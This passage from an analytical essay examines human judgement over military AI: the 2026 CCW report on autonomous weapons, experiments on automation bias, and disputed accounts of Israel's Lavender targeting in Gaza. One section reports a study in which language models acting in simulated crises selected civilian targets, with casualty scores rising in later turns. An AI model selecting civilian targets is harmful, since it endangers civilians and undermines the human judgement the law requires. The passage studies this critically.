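The group adopted its report by consensus on 5 September 2026. The report was summarised by in den Bosch the following week at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference. According to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a definition of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. Italy added that the control may be direct or indirect. The United States called the paragraphs on control and human judgement "critical advances".

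Human Rights Watch and several delegations described what had disappeared. The table compares their accounts with the earlier drafts.

| Element | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Legal assessment by a human | Included | Included | Public accounts do not settle whether it survived |
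| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not named | Required | Removed |
| Limits on the weapon changing its mission parameters | Included | Included | Left for later work, according to France |

The second row matters most for the officer's duty. In their statements, the chair, the United States, Brazil and Human Rights Watch confirm that the report affirms human judgement, and Brazil says that the report contains a baseline of measures to give effect to that judgement. None of them mentions the clause on assessing legal obligations. References to "paragraph 36" are also of little help, because the chair split and renumbered the passage during the session. The States' agreement is therefore best described as a general requirement of human judgement, with the precise mental task still uncertain.

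The loss of predictability and explainability also affects judgement. For example, a commander who cannot find out why a weapon attacked the wrong boat will struggle to prevent the same mistake from happening again. In den Bosch said that the report still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons, a requirement that partly overlaps with predictability and explainability. Brazil nevertheless complained that the report failed to recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

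Accounts differ on which law the report covers. Human Rights Watch says the final text narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL. The chair and Brazil referred to international law applicable in armed conflict, a phrase close to one the United Kingdom had proposed. Their phrase could include human rights law where it applies in war, which would leave room for Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about dignity.

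### Whether the report changes the law

The report is not legally binding. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". According to the UN transcript, she added that they do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and its delegate also declined to treat the report's formulations as settled customary law. She said the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty.

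The ICRC, which wants a treaty, agrees that human control over a weapon's effects is not a new standard. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law already requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Türkiye and the ICRC can therefore both say that the report merely reflects existing law while disagreeing about how much that law requires.

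This supports Lewis and Sweeney, because if human judgement is necessary for compliance, and the text that affirms this creates no new standard, then existing law seems to require human judgement already. A supporter of Jensen could reply that the need is practical, because today's weapons comply with the law only when people supervise them well, and that it would end if a weapon could comply by itself. The statements from the talks do not rule out this reply, although it fits poorly with the December draft's requirement of a legal assessment "by a human".

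Russia also endorses human control but resists any common definition of it. Its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that each State should decide its specific forms and methods. Russia sees no convincing case for additional restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. The United States also sought flexibility over human judgement in the September text, and both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Almost every government can promise human judgement on these terms, because each would set its own definition.

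### Two more years of talks

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the November 2026 Review Conference would open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed negotiations. About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

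The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reported that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference chose a weaker verb for the mandate because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

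Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, 163 States had voted in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine States, including China, abstained. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* also reports that the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. China favours a binding one "when conditions have matured", according to a French researcher quoted in the article.

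The American vote was a change from 2023, when the same committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5. The United States neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But the 2023 resolution mainly asked for States' views and a report, whereas the 2026 resolution called for negotiations, so the difference in text may explain the change as much as a new view of the weapons does.

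General Assembly resolutions do not bind States, and a vote to negotiate new rules leaves open what the existing rules require. The 163 votes are therefore weak evidence of whether an officer must already exercise judgement. They do show that the absence of a treaty does not mean that States are generally content to let machines make these decisions.

Binding rules would also have little effect if the States with significant military capabilities stayed outside them, as Singapore warned in September. Some observers and former military officials nevertheless think States should prepare to move the talks from the CCW to another forum, where one government could not block the rest. South Africa, which supports negotiations, advised against this because competing forums could deepen the divisions.

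### Why Adams's queue falls outside the text

The December draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Before the final report was adopted, in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. If people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, the definition covers that system. He distinguished this from a case in which the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular formation.

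Baker's interceptor falls within the definition because she releases it against incoming drones in general and it selects which ones to attack. Adams's queue of recommended buildings does not, because no weapon fires until he approves. His approval counts as human intervention whether he spends two hours on a building or five seconds. The agreed language on control and human judgement therefore does not apply to him, but the ordinary duties of IHL do.

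The chair's reading depends on capability, so the definition would seem to cover a Patriot battery even when its crew uses manual mode. It would also cover Adams's software if engineers connected it to a weapon and added a setting that skipped his approval.

Excluding decision support leaves an odd gap in the measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The December draft included a provision for States to prevent and reduce this bias as far as possible, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. Adams may be tempted to trust his software too much with every building in his queue, just as a crew may be with an autonomous weapon it supervises. Human approval keeps his software outside the definition, but automation bias can reduce that approval to a formality.

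### Commitments that reach decision support

Other commitments cover military AI more broadly, though none is a treaty. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva on possible rules and next steps. States could discuss decision support there, but the resolution sets no standard for officers who use it.

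The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, comes closer to Adams's situation. States that endorse it commit to training the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits, make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. An army that taught Adams to trust every high score would go against this commitment. But the declaration is voluntary and does not make an unthinking approval unlawful.

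The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have produced similar statements. The "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI. It covers more than weapons, so it is relevant to targeting software, but the word "appropriate" lets each government decide how much involvement is enough. The United States and China did not join the declaration at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

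National rules can be more specific because a ministry can give orders to its own staff. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets up a senior review for certain autonomous weapons and requires realistic testing. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so a program that only recommends buildings to Adams is mostly outside it. Like the CCW text, it lets the appropriate level depend on the circumstances.

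The United Kingdom's JSP 936, a defence policy issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout the armed forces, including decision support. It implements earlier British principles under which people must remain responsible for AI and the relevant individuals must appropriately understand the systems and their outputs. Of these commitments, the requirement to understand bears most directly on rubber-stamping. If Adams cannot explain what a label means or what it is based on, his unit has difficulty showing that he understood the output. Clark's knowledge of the test results might be enough, because the policy does not require every user to inspect the underlying images.

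These documents can still matter in a legal argument. If a State's policy requires officers to guard against automation bias, its lawyers will struggle to argue that checking a recommendation was not feasible. But a State can revise its policy unilaterally, and breaching it does not automatically breach IHL.

### Nuclear weapons and the information behind a decision

Some governments have made a firmer promise about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

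The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise broader than the American–Chinese one. Suppose early-warning software wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a nuclear strike, a promise about the decision alone is kept, even if the software's unchecked warning was the main reason for the order. The 2022 promise also covers the warning stage if it is critical to the decision. No comparable commitment covers the software that selects what Adams sees.

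Even these governments have opposed a broader text. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that States maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia voted against. Their votes did not withdraw the 2022 promise, which concerns particular actions and decisions, whereas the resolution covers entire systems.

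## Experiments on machine advice and the people who take it

Experiments suggest that people defer to machines in some conditions and distrust them in others. Governments that promise to reduce automation bias assume that officers are prone to it. Many lawyers agree, and expect human approval of machine recommendations to become a formality. Until recently, few researchers had tested this assumption on soldiers.

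### How people misuse advice

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. Someone who approves a strike on a home because software has labelled it a weapons store commits an error of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the software raised no alert. For example, someone might not check a courtyard for civilians because a detection program marked nobody there.

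In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed annotations that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss "moral buffering", another motive for accepting a machine's advice. Someone who follows the machine can share the blame with it if the result is terrible.

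Dorsey fears that people estimating casualties will anchor on the first figure they see, and even a conscientious officer can do this. Wood and colleagues warn more generally that the way decision-support systems frame a choice can undermine careful judgement.

Better software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one program mislabels 100 of 1,000 buildings and an alert reviewer catches 80 of the mistakes, leaving 20. A better program mislabels ten, but its reviewer has grown used to correct labels and catches two, leaving eight. The better program would be preferable on Jensen's results-only view because fewer mistakes remain, but its reviewer might not meet the standard of cognitive agency because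 they do much less judging.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Which advice a person rejects matters legally. If Baker wrongly dismisses the label "weapons store", the army loses a target, but if she wrongly dismisses a warning that people are inside, they may die, and she may have neglected a feasible precaution. A single rate of rejected advice does not distinguish between these errors.

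### Aircraft outlines and imaginary drone strikes

Two experiments tested members of the general public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

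People changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested. Automation bias also varied with how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants saw a series of eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies, heard a robot agree or disagree, then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

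The robot gave random answers. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 participants). Across all disagreements, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. A talking humanoid had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

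These participants had a reason to listen to the robot, because the symbol had gone and they couldn't check their answer, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. Those who gave in had also been less sure of their first answer, with an average confidence of about 49 per cent in the first experiment, against 66 per cent for those who held firm. But the robot had told them it was fallible and had given them no evidence that it was accurate. Participants gave in somewhat less often when they had first identified civilians, which suggests that they took the imaginary killing seriously.

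### Cadets, trainee officers and soldiers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check each aircraft against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These shares are low partly because the AI was right in many trials. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

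Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Clark relies on a program in a similar way, but a one-line statement that an adviser has "undergone extensive testing" is much weaker evidence than the results Clark knows.

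Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap between cadets and the public. That is plausible, but they did not assign anyone to receive training or go without it. Cadets took the test three years later than the public and did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, though people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways.

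The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they left out trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, but the number of trials they analysed is close to the total for easier trials with AI advice. If the agreements are still included, many of the responses counted as rejections came from participants who kept an answer that the AI had confirmed. The rates for following wrong advice would then be too low, since some participants would already have agreed with the AI.

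An Australian experiment found no clear effect of AI advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short clips of a person approaching friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. The trainees decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels like those an AI system would produce, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

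In the first series of clear clips, trainees decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of cases with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The labels made no statistically significant difference, even after the researchers blurred the footage. But the sample was small, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect. For one blurred scenario, the researchers' modelled rate of correct decisions was 87 per cent with wrong labels and 70 per cent with none, and even that 17-point gap was not significant.

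The trainees could see the object and had about 20 seconds, which some found too long to feel urgent. They also knew that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. An officer looking at a satellite image of a roof may have no comparable way to notice a mistake.

The experiments closest to real targeting are in *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026). They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. The difference was clearest for strikes that would cause much civilian harm. The researchers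 found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky does not give the size of the difference, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This experiment deserves more weight than experiments with students because of its size, participants and realistic interface. However, a preference for human sources does not show how carefully people checked either source. Suppose soldiers approve 80 of 100 strikes that an analyst recommends and 70 of 100 that a program recommends. They are warier of the program, but they may have approved all 150 strikes without examining the evidence. To measure the soldiers' judgement, researchers would also need to know how many wrong recommendations the soldiers caught.

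Senior officers' stated views also suggest caution. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey measured what officers think they would trust, which may differ from how they act when using an AI system.

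### When there is no correct answer

Researchers cannot mark a judgement about excessive harm right or wrong, which makes it harder to test, but they can see whether advice changes it. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in a command exercise with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would mean about six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers about four million.

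After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The robot and human advisers were almost equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice.

Some cadets might have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again, since there was no comparison group that reconsidered without advice. Deciding about millions of deaths is also very different from deciding on a strike expected to kill four people. Even so, the result should worry an army that wants software to recommend whether a strike is proportionate. If Baker's view of four deaths depends on which recommendation she read last, her judgement is sincere but not very stable. Replacing the program with a staff officer would not obviously help, because the human adviser had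 the same effect.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from what participants had to rely on besides the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online participants | No, the marked image had gone | Most gave in to random disagreement |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Yes, in the easier rounds | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public |
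| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes, by watching the person | Labels had no significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More easily when they received extra detail | They trusted human officers more, until they saw extra detail |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | No correct answer existed | Nearly half changed their choice |

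People seem to defer to machine advice most when they have little other information. No single experiment tested this explanation across all these settings, and both the participants and the tasks differed between experiments. But Holbrook and colleagues' confidence scores are consistent with it, since the least certain participants deferred most often. An officer who sees only a label and a score is in much the same position as those participants, and a good record on tasks with visible evidence is a weak basis for predicting how that officer will behave.

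All these experiments also lacked features of war that could make people rely on AI advice more or less. Nobody died, nobody had worked a twelve-hour shift, and no superior was waiting for more targets. The AI made frequent mistakes, whereas a working system may make one in a hundred, so its users get fewer reminders to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to correct the adviser's omissions. Their results therefore do not show whether cadets would find a family that no program had flagged.

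### Testing the advice itself

The danger of deference also depends on how good the advice is. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested the targeting choices of three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. The models acted for States over several turns in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Drinkall measured how often they selected civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes, and scored their strikes for simulated civilian casualties.

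All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. The average casualty score across the models rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. An officer who checks a model's first few recommendations and assumes the rest will be similar would miss this increase.

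Drinkall tested three publicly available models and does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military work would behave. Much newer models have since replaced all three. The 2026 WARBENCH test included more recent models, but it used different scenarios and measures, so its results cannot be compared directly with Drinkall's. A commander therefore needs results for the exact model and task.

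Good performance on one kind of task may also encourage misplaced trust on another. Examiners at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT and Gemini an A-minus in the college's comprehensive examination, which covered strategy and military culture. Before that, in a May 2025 war game, staff at the college had used a generative AI tool called Donovan. The college's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* reports that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them and lacked geospatial reasoning. A model connected to a calculator and mapping software could avoid much of this.

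An officer who hears that the model earned an A-minus on an examination may reasonably think it is intelligent. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions when it disagreed, even though its answers were random. The grade is evidence of ability, but it does not show whether the model can tell a weapons store from a bakery.

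### Remedies for over-reliance

A common proposal is for officers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. All the participants in the aircraft and drone experiments did this, and most of Holbrook and colleagues' participants still reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. Since no group saw the advice first, the experiments cannot show whether judging first reduced deference. Recording the first judgement is still useful, because an investigator can compare the two answers and ask why the officer changed their mind.

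Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears or by showing the advice only on request. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced over-reliance with such techniques in a task about planning healthy meals. The techniques have yet to be tested in a targeting cell.

Showing evidence has more direct support. In the Israeli experiments, the difference in approval between human and AI sources disappeared once participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes this information as three points of source data for each strike. According to the study's abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

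Closing that gap is an improvement only if the recommendations deserved more trust, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encouraged people to verify the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. This suggests that Baker would benefit more from seeing the original images and when the drone took them than from reading the program's explanation of its label.

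The evidence on extra time is weaker, because none of these experiments isolated its effect. Anna Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), thinks time requirements and similar safeguards may help but are unlikely to be enough. Her example is software that treats an unusual gait as a sign of a threat and so flags a civilian with a disability. If the officer shares that assumption, ten more minutes may not reveal the mistake. Extra time is most useful when the officer has a second source to consult.

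The West Point results make training look promising, but an army would need to compare trained and untrained officers to know how much it helps. Warnings about errors have had mixed results. The Australian trainees knew the labels could be wrong and largely ignored the labels, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants heard the robot describe itself as fallible and usually gave in. Telling Adams that his program makes mistakes may therefore do little if he cannot tell which recommendations are wrong.

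### What this means for a test of actual judgement

Whether a person meets the standard of cognitive agency depends on what that person did with a particular recommendation. The experiments do not justify presuming that officers who use software merely approve its output, or that a human in the process will catch its mistakes. They suggest that an army testing its reviewers on cases with known answers should count responses to right and wrong recommendations separately.

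Suppose a commander gives each of three officers 100 such cases, half with correct recommendations and half with wrong ones. Adams approves everything. Baker rejects 40 of the wrong recommendations and only five of the correct ones. The third officer, who dislikes AI, rejects 40 of each. A high rejection rate is poor evidence of judgement, because the third officer disagrees with the software more often than Baker does but rejects correct recommendations as often as wrong ones.

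Baker's score makes it more likely that she also thought about last night's strike, but doesn't prove it. She may have been exhausted, or the case may have been unlike any in the test. Even if the software influenced her, she may still have performed the duty. Greipl criticises the law's image of a perfectly rational decision-maker who remains in control of technological tools, and Lewis and Sweeney's definition does not require such a person. An officer can give some weight to a recommendation, and even anchor on it a little, while conscientiously trying to establish whether the target is lawful.

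The Australian trainees were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. So if an officer like Baker says afterwards that she judged the target for herself, her sincere belief is weaker evidence than a record of the sources she opened.

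## What is known of human decisions in Gaza and Iran

No public record shows which sources officers opened before they approved strikes in Gaza from October 2023 or in Iran from February 2026. Outsiders rely on official statements, satellite images, and serving or former staff, who mostly speak anonymously. These accounts conflict on what people did between receiving a recommendation and approving a strike, the point that matters most for the legal duty.

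### What the Gospel and Lavender do

Israel began bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, after Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024) noted a few months later that several officials of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had acknowledged using AI-based tools. The IDF confirms that it has the two best-known tools, Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender. Habsora suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to check for links to an armed group. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence about members of such groups.

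*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes the Gospel as part of a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. The army created the directorate to stockpile targets before a war, because it had run short of them in earlier wars.

The dispute is mainly about Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool is either Lavender or closely related to it. Engineers give the tool data on people the military already suspects and on many unlabelled people. The tool then picks out unlabelled people who resemble the suspects. A 2021 book by the unit's commander lists possible signs that someone is a militant, such as sharing a chat group with a known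 militant or often changing phones.

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The denial is hard to reconcile with the officer's presentation, unless the tool was no longer in use or the IDF defines such systems very narrowly. But the presentation shows only that the military had such a tool. Human Rights Watch could not document when, where or how heavily the military relied on it.

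### What six officers told +972 Magazine

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, is the most detailed account of how people used Lavender. It is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with these tools. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

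According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of these selections by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

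The officers said the army also fixed in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. One officer put the limit for a junior militant at 15, and another put it at 20. For a strike on a senior commander, the army sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours, so one officer working ten hours a day could finish the whole list in three weeks.

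If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. The true number could be higher. A sample of several hundred can estimate an error rate within a few percentage points, but only for the score threshold in use at the time. B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets, and that Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data science team said Lavender's training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified. The check may also have missed mistakes about who was carrying a phone, which B. called the most common kind.

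Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and must accept some error. B. put more trust in a statistical method than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The officers' accounts aren't fully consistent. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army supposedly didn't approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. Either the dates are imprecise or officers bombed straight from the lists for only a short time.

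### The Israeli reply and later evidence

In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) rejects as "completely false" reports that the tools choose targets autonomously or support unlawful strikes. It says an intelligence analyst must independently examine the basis and validity of each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A separate operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice. The IDF says its procedures require an assessment of civilian harm and military advantage for every strike, and forbid approving strikes by category. It also told +972 that it had no list of 37,000 people to kill.

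Most of this statement describes what the rules require, while the six officers described what people did, mainly in the first weeks after a massacre. Armies do not always follow their own rules, so both accounts could be partly true. But six people cannot establish how every targeting room worked, and readers cannot question unnamed witnesses.

More soldiers have spoken since the 2024 investigation. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarised testimony that former intelligence personnel gave to Haaretz. One said that reservists in the Targeting Directorate with no intelligence background had looked for minor targets, and that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook "was marked as a target". If so, careless marking did not depend on software. Breaking the Silence has collected about 200 soldiers' testimonies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *تقرير*, which relays a report in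 Le Monde. The Guardian's film NAZA adds military testimony on AI targeting. *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel's bombing of Gaza* (Overton, 2026) compares the film with what was already known. These accounts make the 2024 investigation more credible, although outsiders cannot tell how many of the anonymous witnesses appear in more than one account.

The Jerusalem Post also reported that senior IDF officers disagreed about whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. Their disagreement suggests that analysts were not examining every recommendation thoroughly.

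Outside analysts have interpreted the same evidence differently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, compares such tools to a specialised search engine and finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. It focuses on whether analysts vet the results before passing them to the team that handles the strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written after the Lavender reports, says the evidence pointed to speed over accuracy, though its author had earlier argued that the Gospel played a limited role. It adds that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems. A post for the Lieber Institute is more critical and infers from the reported error rate that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

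*Black Box Warfare* found no automation bias in its experiments with Israeli military personnel, but this does not contradict the officers' accounts. B. says he stopped checking because the protocol required nothing more, and a soldier without automation bias could have followed that protocol.

### Applying the test to both versions

| Question | If the six officers are right | If the IDF is right |
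|---|---|---|
| Who judged that this person was a target? | Nobody individually; commanders accepted the list after a sample | An analyst, with an officer's approval |
| What could reveal a mistake about a man? | Almost nothing | An examination of the sources |
| Who weighed the civilian deaths? | Whoever set the limit for all junior militants | A commander, for each strike |
| Was the duty performed? | Almost certainly not | Yes, if people really did this work and did it well |

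By the officers' account, B. was in much the same position as Adams, who approves without opening the file. The best defence is that B. and his commanders together met Lewis and Sweeney's standard, because the commanders had tested Lavender and judged it reliable enough. But the commanders would still have had to ensure that the army did everything feasible to verify each target, and much more seems to have been feasible.

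Spending 30 minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 19 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. According to the officers, the army bombed men at home because they were easier to find there, so in most cases a delay would not have exposed troops to immediate fire. A mistake could also kill a civilian and his family. Wolf's approach weighs the civilians a check would save against the burden of carrying it out. Under that approach, a check that could detect an error only when the target was a woman is difficult to justify.

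The reported casualty limits would also breach the proportionality rule if officers treated them as the whole assessment. B. said that permission to bomb was "subject to an examination of collateral damage", but the officers described comparing an estimate with a fixed number, without asking what killing a particular junior militant would achieve.

By the IDF's account, analysts and commanders considered every target themselves. An analyst who follows the Gospel's suggestions lets the software determine which targets to examine, but still uses human judgement to examine them. If that account is accurate, the process would probably meet Lewis and Sweeney's standard, at least for verification.

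However, human judgement does not make a strike lawful. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, in a tunnel. Veterans told Haaretz that they could not work out which building he was under, so the planners chose to bring down several occupied ones, and the decision went up to the chief of staff. One veteran said the army had expected about 100 people to be killed or wounded, while Le Monde's sources put the first estimate at about 300. According to figures in Le Monde, the bombing killed 126 people, including 68 children. Nobody describes this decision as rubber-stamping, and the legal question is whether a reasonable commander could have thought so many deaths were not excessive.

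### A thousand targets in a day

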